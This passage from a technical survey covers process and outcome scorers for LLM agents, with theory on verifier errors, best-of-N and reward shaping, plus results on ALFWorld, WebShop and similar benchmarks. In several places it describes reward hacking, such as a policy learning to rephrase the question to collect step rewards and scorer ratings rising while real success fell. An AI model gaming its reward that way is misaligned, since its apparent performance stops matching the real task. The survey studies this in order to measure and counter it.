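The ceiling depends far more on how many bad plans pass than on how many good plans fail. If the scorer passed every good plan but still passed 10% of bad ones, the ceiling would rise only to 53%. If it still passed 90% of good plans but only 1% of bad ones, the ceiling would be 91%. A better agent also raises the ceiling. With the original scorer and an agent whose plans are good half the time, the ceiling is 90%.

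Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no amount of sampling lets a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model succeeds in a single attempt more often than the weak model's attempts are correct when they pass the scorer. In the example above, repeated sampling can't match any agent that succeeds 55% of the time on the first try. They also tested models on short programming problems, using ordinary unit tests as the scorer and a more thorough test suite as the truth. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the unit tests, so a weak model's ceiling is lower than its success rate alone would suggest.

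They also include a penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty for a bad plan is larger than the reward for a good one, the agent in the example does best to submit nothing, since half of its passed plans are bad. In the programming tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation carried no penalty. The simple formula cannot produce such an optimum, because it assumes a passed plan is equally likely to be good regardless of the number of attempts. In practice, tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder and more prone to false passes.

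The formula's main assumption is that the plans for a given task are independent and share the same error rates. These rates differ a great deal across tasks. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved math problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Applying the formula to each task and averaging the results is therefore more accurate than applying it once to the average rates.

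Asking the scorer again may not help either. Suppose one bad plan in eight is so plausible that a judge passes it 80% of the time, and the judge never passes the others. The judge still passes 10% of bad plans overall. A majority vote over three calls raises the pass rate of good plans from 90% to 97.2% and that of bad plans from 10% to 11.2%. The second increase is proportionally larger, so the ceiling drops slightly, from 50% to 49%. With a very large number of calls, it would fall to 47%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling whenever the pass rate of bad plans rises proportionally more than that of good plans, and found that real language-model judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

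### How pruning errors compound

A search that cuts branches early can lose the right plan before the final choice. If only one branch leads to success and it survives each of ten cuts with probability 0.9, it survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. To raise that to 0.9, each cut would have to keep the right branch with probability of about 0.99.

The calculation assumes a single correct branch, independent errors and no backtracking. Agent tasks often have several valid routes, which raises the chance of success. With two correct branches that survive independently, the chance that at least one reaches the end is 58%.

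A wider beam also helps if the scorer's errors are independent. Suppose each partial plan has five possible next steps, one of them right, and the scorer places any given wrong candidate above the right one with probability 2.6%. A search that keeps only the top candidate has a 90% chance of retaining the right one each round, because it must score higher than four wrong candidates (0.974⁴ = 0.9). A search that keeps two has nine wrong candidates to consider from the second round on, but it loses the right one only if at least two of them score higher. After ten rounds, it still has the right branch about 82% of the time, compared with 35% for the search that keeps one.

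Keeping two candidates instead of one does not help when the scorer's errors are systematic. If the scorer ranks the right step last in the 10% of cuts that fail, as it might when that step is a necessary detour, the figure stays at 35%.

Backtracking lets the search return to a branch it wrongly dropped, so a scoring error can delay the right plan instead of eliminating it. If the search detected every wrong turn and got one more independent chance to correct it, the right branch would survive each cut with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and all ten cuts with probability 0.90. A scorer that always gives the same state the same score doesn't provide this second chance by itself. Backtracking works when the wrong branch produces new evidence, for example when the agent finds that the hotel is full and the branch's score drops below that of a plan still in the queue.

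Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a more formal account of how errors build up. They aim to sample outputs in proportion to the policy's own probability times a reward, which differs from finding the single best plan. In one example, the policy writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* earns the reward. The value estimates are exact except that they are too high by a fraction ε after every *a*. Choosing letter by letter then produces too many *a*'s, and the distance from the correct distribution grows in proportion to ε√H, where H is the length of the string. A 10% error therefore becomes serious at around a hundred letters. Every string produced still earns the reward, so the error only distorts the mix of outputs.

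In their second example, the estimates are right but arrive one step late. All candidates for the next step then get the same score, so the scorer gives no guidance. A scorer for agents has a similar problem when it must judge an action before seeing the result.

The proposed remedy is a random walk that can go backwards. At each partial plan, the algorithm either adds a step or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the policy's probability for that step times the estimated value of the resulting plan. The weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current partial plan. Because the same estimate is used to enter a partial plan and to back out of it, errors in the middle of the tree cancel. If every estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final reward is exact, the distribution of finished outputs can be made as close to the correct one as desired.

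This method requires much more computation than a single forward pass. In the basic version, the work grows roughly with H³ rather than H, so a twelve-step plan needs on the order of 1,728 moves instead of 12. The strong guarantee also fails if the scorer gives a promising partial plan a value of zero. An agent can use the method only where it can return to earlier states.

### A value belongs to a policy

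A step's value is a forecast of how well one particular policy will do after taking it, whereas the arguments so far treat a step as either right or wrong. A scorer trained on a weak policy's rollouts can therefore favor the wrong steps for a stronger policy. Suppose the trip-booking agent can compare fares by clicking through pages or by writing a short script. A weak policy succeeds in four of eight rollouts after clicking but only two of eight after starting a script, because its scripts usually crash. A strong policy succeeds in five of eight after clicking and seven of eight after starting a script. A scorer trained on the weak policy's rollouts rates clicking higher, and a strong policy that uses those scores to choose clicking succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 87.5%.

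Search causes a milder version of the same problem even when the model stays the same. If the system filters every later step through a scorer, it will succeed more often than plain rollouts from the same policy. Values estimated from plain rollouts may therefore be too low for difficult steps that the search could handle.

Setlur and colleagues deliberately use this dependence by measuring progress under a separate prover policy. They don't train on progress measured under the agent's own policy because it adds no information. Standard policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely in proportion to their advantage, already computes the agent's own advantages from the final reward, so adding them again doesn't change the direction of the update. They therefore score a step by Q + αA, where Q is its value under the agent's policy, A is its advantage under the prover, and α sets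 the weight of A.

The policy itself, given several tries, is a convenient prover. If the policy succeeds from some point with probability Q, then the best of K tries, judged by a perfect checker, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. The table shows how much this probability differs between two steps.

| Pair of steps (Q under the policy) | Gap with K = 1 | Gap with K = 4 | Gap with K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
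| Easy task: 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Hard task: 0.05 and 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

No single prover is best for every task. The strongest prover can't distinguish the two steps of the easy task, but it distinguishes those of the hard task best.

Setlur and colleagues prove that the policy's guaranteed improvement in one training update grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's actions, and shrinks if the prover ranks those actions in the opposite order from the policy. The proof assumes exact values for every action, so it does not cover the errors of a learned scorer. Their experiments, all in mathematics, used learned scorers. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. With the smallest policy, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. For the largest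 policy, which had 27 billion parameters, a weaker 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the policy's own model.

They also report that when training rewarded steps for their raw value under a strong prover, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so every such step earned a high score.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

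Reinforcement learning has an older answer to that failure. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The safe extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the difference

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

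if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. When these differences are added up along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). All plans for a task start from the same state. If Φ is also zero at every end state, all plans receive the same total bonus and their order does not change. An agent that wanders off and comes back to the same state gains nothing by it.

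A flat bonus of 0.1 for every page the agent opens does not have this form. The agent could open eleven pages and collect 1.1, which is more than the 1 it would get for making the booking. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in earlier reward designs to bonuses of this kind. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the condition is necessary, because any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

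In a deterministic environment, progress scores pass the test. Value serves as Φ, and the scores sum to the final reward r minus the value at the start. Adding them to r with weight α gives (1 + α)r minus a constant, which preserves the order of the plans whichever prover supplied the values.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a version of this that also covers random environments. Using any policy's advantage function as the step reward leaves the task's best policy unchanged. This is not true of raw action values (Q), and they construct a task in which the policy that collects the most Q falls short of the best possible result by at least a third of the reward scale. This can happen because a longer attempt collects Q at more steps. An agent that finishes the job in three steps with Q values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 collects 2.4, while one that spends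 nine steps at 0.6 and then fails collects 5.4.

Jia and colleagues' result for any policy is compatible with the care Setlur and colleagues take in choosing a prover. Jia and colleagues describe which policy is best once training has fully succeeded, while Setlur and colleagues describe how fast training and search get there. Wiewiora supports this reading in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by proving that certain learners make the same updates whether they receive rewards based on a potential or start with that potential as their initial Q-value estimates, so a good potential gives them a head start. A very strong prover also leaves the best policy unchanged, but nearly all of its step rewards are close to zero, and a learned scorer's errors can easily outweigh them.

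The invariance applies only to the total scores of complete plans, so a search with a narrow beam may still drop the best plan halfway through because its progress comes late.

### When outcome data are enough

Jia and colleagues also examine whether training needs step labels, which are expensive. They assume that a trajectory's total reward is the sum of hidden step rewards, and that the learner has a fixed set of trajectories showing only the totals. Their method splits the set in half. On the first half, it fits a function of state and action whose sum along each trajectory matches the recorded total. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and runs any training method that requires step rewards.

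With n trajectories of H steps each, the error in a new policy's estimated performance is at most proportional to H^(3/2) · √(C/n). The coverage term C is the largest factor by which any combination of situation and action is more frequent under the new policy than in the collected data. The data must include every combination the new policy would meet, but they don't have to include its complete sequences of actions.

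This distinction matters a lot for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten choices between two options, the data come from coin flips, and the new policy always takes the first option. The policy's full sequence appears in one of every 1,024 trajectories, but each of its choices appears in half of them. C is only 2 if a state does not record how the agent reached it.

Jia and colleagues show that good coverage mostly prevents step errors from cancelling out in the totals, as when one step is overrated by 0.3 and a later one is underrated by the same amount. If many different beginnings lead to the same state and many different endings follow from it, the totals can be right only if all the beginnings have nearly the same error, and all the endings do too.

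When tasks become twice as long, keeping the same bound requires eight times as many trajectories, even if C does not change. Jia and colleagues do not settle whether better methods could remove this dependence on length. They also assume that the learner can fit the true step rewards.

The coverage condition is harder to meet for language-model agents. If the state is the entire history, as in the usual definition, two different beginnings never lead to the same state. In the example above, the history before the last choice then occurs once in 512 trajectories, so C rises from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that append tokens to a context. The favourable version applies to an agent only to the extent that different histories lead to the same situation, such as the same checkout page with the same items in the basket.

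Another gap between the theorem and common practice is that the theorem concerns hidden step rewards, while the step labels developers pay for are usually judgements of correctness or estimates of value. In a task whose only reward comes at the end, the hidden step rewards are all zero until the last step, so there are no intermediate rewards to recover. The theorem does not show that a scorer trained on outcomes will produce judgements or estimates that guide a search as well as the paid labels do.

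The practical reply to Jia and colleagues is that outcome data are least informative when the agent most needs help. An agent that takes each of ten necessary steps with probability one half succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and the other 999 are all labelled 0. This is compatible with the theorem, because the data cover successful behaviour very thinly, but the guarantee may require far more attempts than anyone can run.

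Setlur and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a toy task where a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens and earned a reward only for the complete sequence. Training on the outcome alone was ineffective. With progress rewards from a prover of medium strength, the policy reached 100% accuracy within 350 iterations, because it also got credit for partly correct sequences. They computed these progress rewards from exact values, which no real scorer can supply. In their mathematics experiments, which used a learned scorer, training with progress rewards matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth of the samples.

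### Best-of-N with a flawed reward

Best-of-N involves no pruning and no training, and a well-known bound limits how far it can move the agent away from its usual behaviour. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are equal. To derive it, rank all possible plans by score and let u be the share of plans that score lower than a given one. For a random plan, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected plans:

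∫₀¹ N·uᴺ⁻¹ · log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

Ties between plans can only reduce the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound. The bound grows slowly with N, from 1.20 at N = 8 to 3.17 at N = 64 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

These small numbers are only partly reassuring, because the bound doesn't depend on how good the scorer is. If one plan in a thousand is bad but scores higher than all the others, best-of-8 selects such a plan 0.8% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

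Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this observation into a theorem. They let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on plans drawn from the agent's policy, and compare best-of-N with some better benchmark policy. A coverage number C describes how much more likely the benchmark's plans are under the benchmark than under the agent's policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short of the benchmark by at most

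C/N + ε·√N

The first term shrinks with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a plan as good as the benchmark's. The second grows because best-of-N can make any plan up to N times more likely, including plans that the scorer badly misjudges. The mean squared error on the selected plans can therefore be N times as large as on ordinary ones. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.67 at N = 16, 0.19 at N = 160 and 0.41 at N = 1,600. These values omit constants, so only the shape of the curve is informative.

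Huang and colleagues also show that more samples can do harm, which an upper bound alone would not prove. They construct cases in which the loss grows with √N, and others in which best-of-N leaves a loss of about ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of N. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) has a related result for systems that may submit several answers. With an inaccurate scorer, the loss levels off above zero as N grows.

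Whether accuracy eventually falls as the number of candidates, N, grows depends on the highest scores that good and bad plans reach. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models selection as a comparison between the best-scoring good plan and the best-scoring bad one. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when the scorer's selection error, the share of good–bad pairs in which it prefers the bad plan, is below one half. For large N, accuracy depends on the extreme scores instead of the average pair. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, and good plans score higher on average but bad plans' scores vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero.

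The bad plans' top score catches up at roughly

N* = exp( (μ_good − μ_bad)² / (2·(σ_bad − σ_good)²) )

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 for good plans and 1.4 for bad ones, N* is about 23. If the second standard deviation is 1.2 instead, N* is about 270,000. A test on pairs of plans could easily miss this difference. The fall to zero is also a product of the normal distribution, which has no highest value. Where many plans tie for the top score, Iyengar shows that accuracy settles at the share of good plans among them.

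Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, that can return plans other than the top-scoring one. It samples N plans and uses their scores to compute a cutoff λ. Each plan gets the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), with λ set so that the average weight is 1. The method then draws fresh plans and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. A larger β makes it favor high scores less strongly. If the policy produces plans with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often and β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.33, and the method returns plans with these scores about 0%, 8%, 33% and 58% of the time. Best-of-N with many samples would almost always return a plan with a score of 0.8.

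With the right β, the loss is at most about ε·√C, the best that any method can guarantee in this setting, and this guarantee does not weaken as N grows. But the right β depends on C and ε, and developers usually don't know either value.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how strongly this counts against best-of-N. Block is an author of both papers. They note that in the earlier experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the new method or needed fewer samples. They also argue that average squared error is the wrong measure, since multiplying all scores by ten changes the error but not the selected plan. Instead, they measure how often the scorer misorders two of the policy's own outputs, and judge the selected output by how often it beats a fresh sample from the policy. By these measures,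 best-of-N with a tuned N is optimal. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking in their analysis, and they propose a variant to prevent it.

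## Agent trials with scorers trained on the outcomes of rollouts

Theoretical results cover the effects of scoring errors of a given size, but not how good a scorer developers can build. Several studies have trained scorers without human labels for individual steps. The agent attempts many tasks, a program checks the results and assigns each attempt a final reward, and the researchers convert these rewards into a label for each step. They then train a language model to predict the labels, use its scores to choose the agent's actions or plans, and measure whether the agent completes more tasks.

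### The test environments

Most of these trials use the same few simulations. One of them is ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The agent gets a goal, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and types commands such as "go to shelf 1" to achieve it. It has to guess where mugs are usually kept, and it gets no reward until the end. The game has six types of task, and the usual test of generalisation has 134 tasks.

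WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets a request, such as one for black non-slip women's sandals under $50, and has to search, open product pages, choose options and buy a product. The final reward is between 0 and 1, so a partly suitable purchase can receive partial reward.

These tasks are short. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert demonstrations average 4.9 steps in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in SciWorld, a text simulation of basic science experiments. Scores from different studies are not directly comparable, even in the same environment, because some studies count completed tasks and others average a partial reward, and the step limit in WebShop ranges from 5 to 10.

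### Averaging rollouts and retraining the policy

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used the most direct kind of label, a Monte Carlo estimate, which is the average final reward of the rollouts that pass through a step. The policy attempted each task several times from the start, so no intermediate state had to be restored, and Choudhury pooled the attempts that took the same action after the same history. However, attempts soon diverge, so many later steps occur in only one attempt and their label is that attempt's result alone.

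The scorer learns from these labels by minimising a cross-entropy loss:

L = −[ Q̂ · log Q + (1 − Q̂) · log(1 − Q) ]

where Q̂ is the label and Q the scorer's prediction. A label of 0.75 counts as a 75% chance of success.

Choudhury then trained the policy to choose steps that the scorer rated highly, while keeping it close to its previous version. Choudhury used the new policy's rollouts to train a new scorer, and repeated this cycle three times. A scorer's forecasts apply to the policy that produced its training rollouts, so retraining keeps them only one update out of date. The policy and the scorer were both versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the share of the 134 ALFWorld tasks that each policy completed, first alone and then with a scorer choosing among 16 proposals at every step.

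| Policy | Alone | With a scorer choosing each step |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

A difference of three percentage points is only four tasks in this test. The gain from choosing steps is distinguishable from chance only after round 1, where it amounts to fourteen tasks. Most of the overall improvement came from training. The trained agent also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 76.1% of the tasks, but Claude was only prompted, while the smaller model had been trained on thousands of games from the same environment.

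The training was fragile. In one run, with a scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the scorer's ratings on validation tasks kept rising. This is over-optimisation as defined earlier. Choudhury trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping to detect the problem, but all their ratings rose too, so only measuring real success revealed it.

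Success in another run with 10,000 rollouts fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Mixing in the advantage under a separate reference policy, much as Setlur and colleagues do with their prover, steadied training and raised success to 82%, although the reference policy reached only 65%. But the reference policy's values came from 70,000 rollouts, so some of the stability may be due to the extra data.

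Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, is for tasks where no program can check the result but expert demonstrations exist. It relies on an identity that links the reward for a single step to the action values before and after it:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy would take there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The scorer learns to make this difference large for the expert's steps and small for the policy's own. With 10,000 demonstrations from an agent that completed 91.0% of the tasks, the policy reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. Plain imitation of the same demonstrations gave 63.4%, because a policy that only imitates has trouble recovering once it strays from the expert's path. The outcome-trained version reached 85.8% after two rounds, one task fewer than the version trained with demonstrations. The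 demonstrations therefore sped up learning but did not clearly improve the final policy.

### Passing results up a search tree

A search tree spends its rollouts more selectively. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on some expert demonstrations from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, and then had it explore further tasks from these environments with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The average reward of several rollouts gives each newly expanded state its first value. If an earlier state has value V after N visits and gains k new children, back-up changes its value to

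V ← (V · N + sum of the children's values) / (N + k)

If a state has a value of 0.5 after four visits and its two new children have values of 0.9 and 0.7, its value becomes (4 × 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 6 = 0.6. The search returns more often to promising branches, so these averages are weighted towards good continuations and can exceed what the policy would achieve without the search. Xia and colleagues dropped states with few visits and trained a scorer to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the value from the tree.

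They compared this scorer with two that require fewer resources. The first, an implicit reward model, learned only from the final rewards of 16 complete attempts per task. It scores a step by the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference copy. The second was a prompted judge, an 8-billion-parameter model with no reward training. Each scorer chose among five complete attempts by a Llama 3 policy of the same size that had no training on the tasks. The test covered nine tasks, six of them from environments outside the scorer's training data.

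| Method | Average score over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| One attempt, always taking the likeliest output | 52.7 |
| Best of five, prompted judge | 52.1 |
| Best of five, implicit reward model | 54.7 |
| Best of five, scorer trained on tree values | 61.5 |
| Beam search, scorer trained on tree values | 63.3 |

The gain of 8.8 points from best-of-five is large and extends to most of the unfamiliar environments. In BabyAI, where an agent moves through a grid of rooms and objects, the score rose from 52.1 to 70.6, though BabyAI resembles two of the training environments. In a maze game the score rose from 52 to 80, but every maze score in the paper is a multiple of four, which suggests that the test had about 25 mazes and the gain was seven mazes. On a set of formal planning puzzles, best-of-five lowered the score from 37.7 to 33.3, although beam search raised it to 41.4.

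The prompted judge's weak result is little evidence about judges in general. The model was small, and Xia and colleagues note that when they raised the number of candidates, long inputs exceeded its token limit and were truncated. The implicit model is a stronger alternative to the tree-trained scorer. With a policy already trained on the three familiar environments, both learned scorers raised ALFWorld success from 71.6% to 94.8%, and the tree-trained scorer was ahead only on WebShop and SciWorld.

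Xia and colleagues also argue that training a scorer generalises better than training the policy. They reworded the available actions in ALFWorld's instructions in five ways. AgentGym, a policy trained on ALFWorld, completed 61.9% of tasks with the original wording but averaged 36.3% across all versions. An untrained policy paired with a trained scorer fell only from 54.5% to 52.4%. The scorer evidently still worked with the new wording, but the comparison favours it because its policy had never learned the original commands and so did not rely on them.

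A further test removed the agent's reasoning and the environment's replies from the scorer's input, leaving little more than the list of actions. The average fell only from 61.5 to 58.3, so much of the scorer's usefulness comes from recognising promising sequences of actions. That can work well in a simulated kitchen, but it would not help to detect that an agent has misread a search result.

Lin and colleagues passed values up the tree by a different rule, taking the best child instead of the average:

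Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

with γ = 0.9. In the trip-booking example, two of eight continuations succeed after the agent buys the non-refundable ticket. Averaging labels that step 0.25. Taking the maximum labels it close to 1, reduced only by the discount, because at least one continuation works. The maximum suits an agent whose later steps will also have guidance, since it may find that continuation, but a single lucky success earns the same credit as a reliable route.

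To limit computation, Lin and colleagues branched only from the first few steps and stopped extending a branch once it ended with zero reward. They also rescaled the values in each tree to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 then means a step is good relative to the other steps explored for that task, and no longer estimates a probability of success.

The policy and scorer were both built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. At each step, the policy proposed two actions and the agent took the one with the higher score. With the same search budget, the baseline generated six complete attempts and kept the one with the highest true reward.

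| Test (average reward, out of 100) | Policy alone | Best of six by true reward | Guided at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| SciWorld, new tasks | 53.0 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 67.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |

No scorer can choose better among finished attempts than the true reward does. Step-level guidance did better than choosing with the true reward because it changes which attempts the agent makes. For example, on one ALFWorld task, the unguided agent cooled a lettuce, put it on the counter as instructed, and then kept opening and closing the fridge until its steps ran out. The scorer gave the action "close fridge 1" a score of only 0.10, and the guided agent finished the task.

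The absolute numbers warrant some caution because the published QLASS procedure also keeps the attempt with the best true reward when it generates several. A deployed agent would rarely know the true reward.

### Labels from the scorer's own predictions

Xi and colleagues use temporal-difference learning instead of pooling rollouts or building a search tree. This classic method corrects earlier forecasts with later ones. Their policy attempts each task 16 times, and the scorer's own forecasts along each attempt help produce the labels.

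Let Mₜ be the scorer's current prediction after step t, with the true final reward in place of the last prediction. Leaving out discounting, the apparent gain from a step is δₜ = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁. The step's estimated advantage also includes the later gains, each with a smaller weight, and the label adds that advantage to the earlier prediction:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Âₜ

Suppose the scorer predicts 0.5 after the first step and 0.4 after the second, and the third step then completes the task for a reward of 1. The gains for steps two and three are −0.1 and +0.6. With λ = 0.95, the paper's value, the label for step two is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.97. The label would equal the final reward if λ were 1 and the scorer's prediction of 0.4 if λ were 0. The final reward has less weight in the labels of earlier steps. Ten steps before the end, it has 60% of the weight, and the scorer's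 intermediate predictions have the rest. Including these predictions reduces the noise from a single lucky or unlucky ending, but risks training the scorer on its own errors.

Xi and colleagues call the action value "promise" and the advantage "progress", and train the scorer on both. One part of the loss is the squared error of the predicted value. The other is the squared error of the predicted change between consecutive steps:

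( (Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁) )²

The progress term penalises errors that distort comparisons between neighbouring steps. Overrating every step of an attempt by 0.2 adds no penalty under this term, but overrating a single step by 0.2 is penalised twice, for the false rise into that step and the false drop after it. The trained scorer still outputs a single value estimate for each step, and the search doesn't use progress as a separate score. Removing the progress term lowered performance with every sampling method tested.

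The main baselines were an outcome reward model and a simpler step scorer that labels every step in an attempt with the attempt's final reward. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter policy using beam search that keeps eight partial plans and tries eight continuations of each. TextCraft is a game of making items from ingredients.

| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
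| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Final reward as the label for every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The advantage is large on two tasks and negligible on BabyAI, with 90 to 100 test tasks in each. The outcome model did especially badly with a policy of half a billion parameters. As the beam widened from two to eight, its success rate on WebShop fell from 19.5% to 8.0%, while the promise-and-progress scorer's rose from 30.5% to 62.5%. One would expect this if models trained on finished attempts can't rank unfinished ones, as Xie and colleagues found for chatbot responses.

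The paper's headline claim, that its method is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the baselines, refers to sampling at test time. On average across the three agent tasks, best-of-N with the method needed about an eighth as many attempts to match the baselines. The saving in labelling was smaller. Monte Carlo labels, from 16 rollouts at every step of one attempt per task, took 1.9 times as many tokens as the method's temporal-difference labels on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. They also gave slightly worse results, for example 72.0% against 74.0% on WebShop with 64 attempts. However, the Monte Carlo baseline used hard labels, and soft labels, which average the rollouts, might have narrowed the gap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that temporal-difference labels are better in general.

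### Predicting values or ranking actions

In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues trained their scorer on preferences between actions instead of numerical values. They argue that values from a limited tree search are too imprecise to fit exactly, but good enough to separate better actions from worse ones.

They took the attempt with the highest reward from each tree and paired the action at each step with the alternative that had the lowest estimated value. They trained the scorer on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred output more probable relative to a reference model and the rejected one less so. As in the implicit reward model, an action's score is a scaled log ratio of its probabilities under the scorer and the reference model, but here the training pairs are individual steps from the same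 history.

The scorer had 1.3 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini, the policy that collected the data, had 3.8 billion. Using the scorer to choose among five proposed actions at each step raised Phi-3-mini's average reward from 0.30 to 0.61 on WebShop and from 0.20 to 0.35 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Keeping the best of five complete attempts by true reward gave 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotPotQA. The scorer's margin over that baseline is substantial on WebShop but tiny on HotPotQA, where the test had 100 questions.

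Training on step-level pairs also helped, as a scorer trained on pairs of whole trajectories reached only 0.50 on WebShop with the same five proposals. Together with Xia and colleagues' overall result for the implicit model, this suggests that branching at individual steps provides information that whole attempts don't easily yield, although it requires more interaction with the environment.

Zhai and colleagues didn't train a regression model on the same trees, so their results don't show that ranking is better than predicting values. Choudhury made a closer comparison on ALFWorld with 70,000 rollouts, training one scorer to predict values and another to rank pairs of actions whose values differed by at least a set margin. The policies trained against the two scorers did about equally well. Choudhury had expected ranking to help, and suggests that it didn't have enough data, since a pair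 requires different actions from the same state and most states occurred only once.

Preference training also doesn't put scores on the common scale that best-first search needs, because the loss depends only on score differences between actions from the same history.

### A small value model for a search agent

*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks AI Research, tested a scorer with a much more capable agent on longer tasks. The agent answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. In one test, BrowseComp-Plus, it must identify a person, place or work from several clues scattered over about 100,000 documents, and an attempt can take up to 200 steps. The policy was GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that scored 44.7% on the test before training and 59.6% after reinforcement learning on similar questions.

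The value model has only 4 billion parameters. Every token that the policy wrote in an attempt is labelled with the attempt's final result, 1 or 0, so the developers need no trees, restored states or extra rollouts. A single label is often misleading, because a good search query in a failed attempt gets a 0. But over many attempts, the model minimises cross-entropy by predicting the share of attempts that succeed from that point, which is the value. Xi and colleagues used a similar method as a baseline and found it weaker on WebShop and TextCraft.

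At each step, the policy writes two candidates and the agent continues with the one the value model rates higher. The candidates can be search queries, summaries of the work so far or final answers. The system runs several of these searches in parallel and adds up the value model's scores for each distinct answer. With 17 searches, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 70.4%. This weighted vote did better than a simple majority vote, so the scores carried useful information. It also did better than keeping the single highest-rated attempt, which fits the theoretical warning that best-of-N exposes the system to the scorer's worst overestimates.

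Much of the gain would probably have come from sampling alone. A related version of the agent, trained on two kinds of task, went from 58.5% to 69.5% on the same test without a value model. It made 20 ordinary attempts, read the 20 answers and wrote a final one. The difference between 70.4% and 69.5% is two questions out of 230. The comparison is also uneven. The policies differ, and 17 guided searches with two candidates per step require the policy to write about as many steps as 34 ordinary attempts. According to the report, however, the unguided method was levelling off, so the value model may raise the limit slightly.

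### Gains with stronger policies

Each trial measures how much a scorer improves a particular policy at a particular budget. Most of the policies had between half a billion and 8 billion parameters, and even the strongest are well behind current models. Two of the studies tried their scorers, without retraining them, on policies other than the one that generated the training data. AgentRM's figures in the table are averages over its nine tasks, out of 100, with the best of five attempts. Zhai and colleagues' figures are average rewards on WebShop, out of 1.

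| Scorer | Policy | Alone | With scorer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRM | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.3 | 19.2 | 2.9 |
| AgentRM | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 36.7 | 43.5 | 6.8 |
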